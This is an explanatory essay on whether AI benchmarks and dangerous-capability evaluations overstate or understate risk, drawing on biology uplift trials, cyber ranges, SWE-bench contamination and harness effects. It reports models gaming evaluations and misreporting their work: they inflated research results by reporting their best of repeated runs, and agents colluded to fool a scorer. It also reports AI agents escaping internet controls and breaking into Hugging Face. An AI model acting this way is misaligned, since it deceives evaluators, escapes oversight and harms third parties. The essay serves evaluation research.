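Rankings are also less likely to hold for language models. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts Hardt's argument for models trained on the same data, but points out that rankings can change when the training data differ. Frontier developers train on different and mostly undisclosed data. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared.

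*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested a form of preparation that needs no such training set. Two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, initially ranked the models differently, but their rankings were much more alike after preparation.

When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding new models can also reverse the order of two existing ones, even if neither has changed. Suppose the benchmark adds up each model's places on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4. Model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, for a total of 5. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's total rises to 6, so B wins with 5.

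Roth found that switching to a different performance measure changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. Leakage can also produce a ranking when there is no real difference between models. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models appeared far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks in the four papers that made this comparison, and the advantage disappeared.

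Even a perfectly stable ranking is enough to answer only some questions. Suppose a developer decides that any model able to complete at least half of a set of realistic computer break-ins needs extra protections. The developer knows only the benchmark scores in the first column below. The other two columns show two possible sets of scores on the realistic tasks. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Realistic tasks, if harder than the benchmark | Realistic tasks, if easier than the benchmark |
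|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| B | 55% | 35% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 48% | 85% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so a security company that wants the most capable one for testing its own defences should choose C, whichever of the last two columns is true. The developer needs to know which is true, because it has to know which models are over the 50% threshold. On the benchmark, B and C are over it. In reality, either none of the models is or all three are, and the ranking doesn't show which.

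If several models had results from both tests, a developer could work out the level by fitting a line, as Recht and colleagues did. But for the most serious harms, nobody can run the realistic test in full. A ranking also helps if one model's level is already known. If C is safely below the threshold and the order holds, then A and B are below it too. This is little help to a developer whose newest model ranks highest, because no model above it can serve as a reference.

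Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. The interviewees treated scores as a sign of which model was better, but disagreed about whether that was enough to base a decision on. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to point developers towards better models, and as a certificate, to justify trusting a particular model.

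Koyejo notes that a developer misled by a compass usually wastes a training run, whereas a bad certificate can expose users and bystanders to harm, though they had no part in the test. A company that distrusts a benchmark can try the model on a small scale before committing to it. A regulator often has to demand evidence before anyone uses the system, and that evidence comes from developers with a strong incentive to optimise for whatever score the rule is based on.

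## The view that dangerous capability evaluations overstate the danger

A developer whose model scores high on a dangerous capability evaluation may delay its release or spend months building protections. That is worthwhile only if the score reflects what the model would add to a real attack. There are good reasons to suspect that these scores often overstate it, much as randomly splitting data into training and test sets overstates accuracy in Wi-Fi sensing.

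### Tests cover what is easy to mark

Testing a model hundreds of times requires tasks that can be done on a computer, come with all the necessary information and have an answer that a program can check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI give this as one reason why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. Another is that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark. They had office work in mind, but both reasons also apply to tests for danger. Someone planning an attack has to obtain equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and keep going for weeks, and a program can't check these things against an answer key.

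Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of them necessary, and a benchmark covers the six that are easy to mark. With the model's help, an attacker gets through each of those six 90% of the time and each of the other four 30% of the time. The benchmark score is 90%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is

$$0.9^6 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4%.

The newest models still do worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, met the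 standard for an employee. However, an attacker doesn't need a model to meet that standard, and can repair a flawed result or try again.

### A trial with 153 novices

Results on biology benchmarks have caused particular alarm. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Until then, developers could cite scores below expert level as evidence against a serious risk. But the new scores did not show whether a beginner could use a model's answers to get results in a laboratory.

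Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

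The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The table combines that result with the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
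| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people who used models completed the core tasks, compared with five who did not. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four (P = 0.759). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture (P = 0.059), where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

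Hong, Kleinman and colleagues offer two explanations for why the trial's results differed from the benchmarks. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. If so, the benchmarks overstated the danger. The participants may also have failed to use the models effectively, in which case the trial understated the danger. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

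The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. If novices with those advantages and unfiltered models seldom succeeded, someone who also had to find a laboratory would presumably do worse. But the trial was harder in other ways, because participants could work only during their four-hour sessions, had no one to ask for help and had to stop after eight weeks.

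### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

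| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, which supports the view that people had read too much into the benchmarks. But the virologists also overestimated how many novices would succeed without any model, by a factor of more than four (first column). Some of the alarm may therefore have come from underestimating how hard the laboratory work is for a beginner rather than from overrating AI.

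The result changed forecasts of actual harm less than one might expect. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore regarded such a trial as relevant to the danger, but a fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled their original estimate.

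### How much nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to learn much about the models' effect. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result if models doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%.

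The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the tasks, with a higher share of people than in the comparison group reaching the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results count against a very large effect, but they are consistent with a doubling of a novice's chance of success, which would matter a great deal if the harm in question is a pandemic.

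The trial also tests the arithmetic of the ten-stage attack. If success at each core task were independent, multiplying the three success rates would predict that 2.0% of people with models and 1.2% of those without would complete all three. The actual shares were 5.2% and 6.6%. People who managed one task were more likely to manage the others, partly because they had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. A long series of difficult stages therefore offers less protection than multiplication suggests, because the same capable person may get through all of them. The trial's average describes an ordinary beginner, but a developer has more reason to worry about the few people who are most capable and persistent.

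The models in the laboratory trial are also out of date, as is usual by the time such a trial is published. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Later models are much more useful for at least some technical work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Claude Fable 5 to speed up a piece of software needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in the laboratory trial. Gains on software may not carry over to laboratory work, and the forecasters expected little change there. They predicted a success rate with models of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But they had been badly wrong about the first trial, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

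### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Programming offers a cleaner comparison between automatic tests and human judgement, because people can judge the same work that was tested. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works.

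In March 2026, METR published a study of whether projects' own developers would accept such fixes. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI contributions to three projects and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The AI contributions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. Because maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, METR treated 68% as the maximum, so a model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

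After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. They rejected many for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They also found fixes that broke other code or did not solve the problem, which the tests had missed.

METR does not conclude that the models could not produce acceptable work. A human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and revises the code, but the models had one attempt and no comments. Better prompts might have prevented much of the untidiness. The study's evidence that the gap was widening over time is weak, because it largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

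For dangerous capabilities, the reason for each rejection matters more than the number of rejections. Maintainers turn down clumsy code because someone will have to look after it for years. A criminal who needs a program to work once doesn't have that concern, so rejections for style are weak evidence that evaluations overstate the danger. Fixes that didn't work are stronger evidence, because an attack program that only appears to work is useless to the attacker.

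### When the model has seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified also suffered from contamination, which no maintainer could have spotted. Its tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of the reasons.

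To look for memorization, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. In one case, Google's model needed only the problem's identification number.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the name and the software version that had introduced the setting. If the model solved all 31 problems from memory, this added about six points to its score.

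The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers checked 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tests either rejected correct solutions for lacking an unstated detail or checked for features that the description never mentioned. These flaws affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the information it was given would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. Among the top scores, differences between models depended heavily on which models had been exposed to the answers.

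OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's problems are broken too. Models' scores on its public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The more lenient of OpenAI's two audits found that 72.6% of the problems were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the broken problems have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI says it uses such scores in its safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

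Contamination gives less reason to discount a test of danger than a test of programming skill. A memorised fix does not show that a model can repair new software, but a memorised answer to a question about a pathogen could help an attacker as much as one the model had worked out. The inflation of scores by contamination matters when the test is meant to show that the model could cope with a new problem the attacker would face, such as an unfamiliar network.

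### Inventing a training method

Developers also test whether models can do AI research, because a model that could improve its successors without human help might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Most of these tests also use tasks that a program can mark. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that research involves much more than such narrow tasks.

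Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test from Epoch AI. They took a training technique from a recent paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and tested whether models that had never seen the paper could invent something as good. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

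GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the improvement that the human method achieved, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied existing techniques.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. Among ten runs that differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can seem to help. The models' reasoning included the fact that this would inflate their scores. An evaluator who relied on their write-ups would have greatly overestimated their ability to do research.

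By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source, but it still did not match the paper's result. Contamination had changed the task from inventing a method to carrying out a known one, and the models fell short on that as well.

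The test covers one technique from one paper, and many human researchers would also fail to match a successful piece of published research. Models can also speed up research considerably while people still supply the ideas, as the participants with Fable 5 found in METR's software task. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these abilities are growing quickly, and add that they are becoming harder to measure.

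### A hardened network with nobody watching

Many early tests of hacking ability were puzzles in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised these puzzles as too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring an attacker would meet in a real company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Ghanem worked, moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

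*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
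| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Several conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the models a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use.

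Luck is not a plausible explanation for twelve successes in twelve runs, since a true success rate below 78% would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. But repeating the test cannot show what would happen on a network with defenders. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour and always stops an intruder it notices. The chance that an attack lasting $t$ hours goes unnoticed is $0.9^t$. That is about 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median run, 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's, and 57% for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

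The 10% figure is invented, and a model that knew defenders were present might work more quietly or more slowly. Still, the example shows how much the missing defenders could matter and how quickly a faster model reduces the protection they provide. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could also try 100 companies for under $17,000 and would need only a few of them to be inattentive.

The range was difficult in other respects. AISI spent five months building it with a security company, followed many of the practices recommended to real organisations and did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same head start, that alone was not enough. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". The NCSC's response is titled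 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Attacks outside the laboratory give a rough check on such tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That summer, models had reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. At that point, the view that tests overstated the danger fitted the evidence well.

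By late November the evidence fitted this view less well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in such attacks since September. The agency stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. They had gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, often from cheap open models. This partly supports the view, since most attackers were not using AI to break into hardened networks. But a model could also fail Zero Energy completely and still help a criminal get into a badly maintained network.

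## The view that dangerous capability evaluations understate the danger

Before a release, one team tests the model for a limited time with the tools available to the team. Someone who wants to misuse the model after release may have much longer, and can use better tools as other people publish them. On this view, a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation may only reflect how far the testers got before they stopped.

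OpenAI takes this position in its safety framework. It treats any one-off attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, according to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with the best harnesses available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and still allows that others may get more out of the model later.

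### From the prompt to the computing budget

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that testers get from a model and the best score that someone else could get from it. If $C(e)$ is the model's score with elicitation $e$, and $E$ contains every set-up an attacker could put together, the gap is

$$\max_{e \in E} C(e) - C(e_{\text{test}})$$

The size of this gap depends on the attacker as well as the model, because a criminal gang and an intelligence service can put together different set-ups. The gap can be negative if the testers have something that attackers lack, such as a model with its safeguards switched off.

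Testers' choices can lower a model's score at every stage, starting with the prompt. In the software tests described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the prompt tells the model not to change the project's own tests. Without that warning, a model might write a sound fix but rename a function and edit the tests to match, and the fix would fail the automatic grading.

The tools Epoch AI gives the model are a command line and two ways of editing files. A model that can run its program and read the error message can often correct mistakes that it would otherwise have to avoid on the first try. The harness controls what information the model gets at each step and what it can remember.

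Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and anyone can do it to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to estimate the worst that others could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists several reasons why this may not have reached the model's maximum capability. The fine-tuning data was limited in size and variety, and the tools were basic. OpenAI had also filtered some documents relevant to weapons out of the original training data, and an attacker might put such material back.

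The computing budget pays for longer reasoning, longer runs and more attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on a set of puzzle games at different levels of reasoning effort. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the highest. (Oddly, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort at all.)

Small losses multiply, so a model that loses 10% of its performance to each of nine separate choices keeps only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. But only three of the nine steps rest on measurements from that benchmark, and four of the nine also involve switching to a different model. The illustration therefore shows how far a poorly equipped study could fall behind the frontier, though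 it probably exaggerates how much any single model would gain from better elicitation.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, gives players no instructions. They have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. It doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but it offers unusually clear evidence about the effect of harnesses, because testers have run the same models on it with different harnesses.

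OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly at first. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

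OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The table shows the best score for each of three OpenAI models in the standard harness and in one adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores cover only the public games.

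| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores date from November 2026, reached 100% only with the special set-up. In the standard harness, moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added 7.6 points. Changing GPT-6 Astra's harness added 37.2 points, almost five times as much. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. A tester with only the standard harness would have concluded that the model was well short of mastering games it could complete.

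Epoch AI had a similar experience with SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, computing environment and limits on how much text a model could process, then re-tested the main models. Epoch AI says their scores improved "significantly" but gives no figure. Because all three changed together, the harness may account for only part of the improvement. Epoch AI now leaves the older results out of its default graph, since anyone comparing scores from before and after the upgrade could mistake a better test set-up for a better model.

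### Old models in new papers

Officials and journalists often learn what AI can do from academic studies, which tend to test models that are no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag in an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

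The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the tests. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

The existence of the lag is well established, but its size depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read stated this. For the others, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median lag to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, so 3.52 could be too low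 for the field as a whole.

Poor reporting makes the problem harder for readers to spot. Only 21.2% of the papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning stated in the full text whether that feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The audit only indirectly supports the view that tests understate danger. It covers academic papers, whereas developers test their newest models before release. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not re-run any study, so they cannot say how many conclusions a better model would overturn. The lag matters most for uplift trials, which are slow to run and publish.

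### Novices at a computer

Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit from models for novices, but a trial on computer-based tasks, with models from the same period, found a large benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial. The researchers, mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

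The study tested two groups of novices. In the first, ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several leading models. In the second, 47 people who had a technical background and could program typically did one long task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

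Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of accuracies is smaller. Accuracy without models was about 5%, so the calculation is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 0.18$$

which agrees with the reported rise to "over 17%". Novices with models therefore gave about three and a half times as many correct answers. The 95% range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, rules out a small effect on these tasks.

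The table gives average scores on some of the tests. The experts could use the internet but not models.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| One programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
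| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices' results in this comparison come from ten people. Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find.

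The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. On the molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the 25.3% scored by novices using models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An uplift trial may therefore understate what someone more skilled at using models could do with them, and Hong and colleagues make the same point about their laboratory trial. Safeguards seemed to be little obstacle, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them trouble.

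But if a model can answer most of the questions by itself, a trial like this mainly measures whether novices pass on its answers. The result then has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks. It shows that novices can now get expert-level answers to difficult questions, but not that they can use those answers in a laboratory.

Researchers had run about a dozen uplift trials in biology by mid-2026. On computer-based tasks, most of the results favoured people with access to models and a few showed no benefit, but only a couple of the gains were statistically significant. Some participants in the early trials used public models that refused to help, which may partly explain why the results differed. Two trials tested novices in a laboratory, and neither found a significant effect. Nobody had published a trial of experts doing laboratory work.

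### Whether help for experts matters more

That missing trial may be the most important one, because experts should benefit from a better model before novices do. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A developer who waits until novices succeed in a trial may learn of the danger long after trained people have begun to benefit.

Past attackers had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. A model might help such people most by supplying the one skill they lack.

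On the other hand, there are far more novices than experts. The numbers in the following example are all invented. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a mass attack. That makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Suppose also that the attack has ten independent stages. An expert has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of nine stages and a 5% chance at the tenth, which a model raises to 50%. A novice has a 30% chance at every stage, which the model raises to 50%.

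| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 0.2 | 300 |
| Chance of success without a model | 3.2% | 0.0006% |
| Chance of success with a model | 32% | 0.1% |
| Expected successes without a model | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Expected successes with a model | 0.06 | 0.3 |

Novices account for most of the risk once a model is available, even though each novice still almost always fails, whereas the small risk without a model comes mostly from experts. The example therefore does not support ignoring novices. It shows why a trial of novices could mislead, since a success rate of one in a thousand would look like zero in any trial researchers could afford to run.

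Anthropic tested trained biologists in 2026 and found that they planned better with a model than with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. Measuring the effect on experts is difficult because a researcher with three years' experience is hardly comparable to one with twenty. One solution is to compare each expert's own performance on two matched tasks, one done with a model and one without, with half of the experts using the model first.

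### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most hacking tests use simulated networks, which leaves doubt about whether a model would succeed against a real one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company during a test, though they had not been instructed to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

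*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators came from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI.

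The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known software flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

This would have been hard to predict from the models' test scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, scored only 30.3% on ExploitGym, according to figures published by the programmer Simon Willison, and it failed every attempt at the UK institute's hardest cyber range. ExploitGym scores each agent on its own task, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group, and a test of isolated agents could not have measured this cooperation.

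But the comparison with the 30.3% score is imperfect. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model of similar scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the benchmark's impossible tasks lower every score obtained without cheating. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, so even rare behaviour had many chances to appear. One incident shows that the models could break into a real company under those conditions, but not how often they would succeed.

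More accurate scores might not have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The company already had evidence of the danger from the models' behaviour during tests, rather than from their scores.

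The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how each of them had obtained its answer, and they worked hard to get around this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put it in place. The agents got into Hugging Face despite this mistake.

Some of the finer details are uncertain because the investigators had to use their own AI agents for much of the transcript analysis. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators acknowledge these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

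### How far the estimate can rise

Critics object that this view is impossible to disprove. If a model fails a test, someone can blame the harness, and if it fails again with a better harness, they can blame that one too. Defenders of larger gait datasets have the same problem when they attribute every failure to a condition missing from the data.

Testers can partly answer this by checking whether the score still rises as they put in more effort, but a score can level off in one harness and go much higher in another. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 16.2 points from medium to high reasoning effort, by 4.5 points at the next level and by 3.4 at the last. A tester could reasonably have concluded that the model was approaching its limit at around 65% or 70%, but it scored 99.9% in a different harness. Testers therefore need to vary the harness and the tools as well as the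 budget before they treat a plateau as the model's limit, and even then someone may invent a better harness.

The opposite worry is that an adapted set-up fits the test too well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. A harness can also contain knowledge of the games that is useless elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI, which had used GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to support a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

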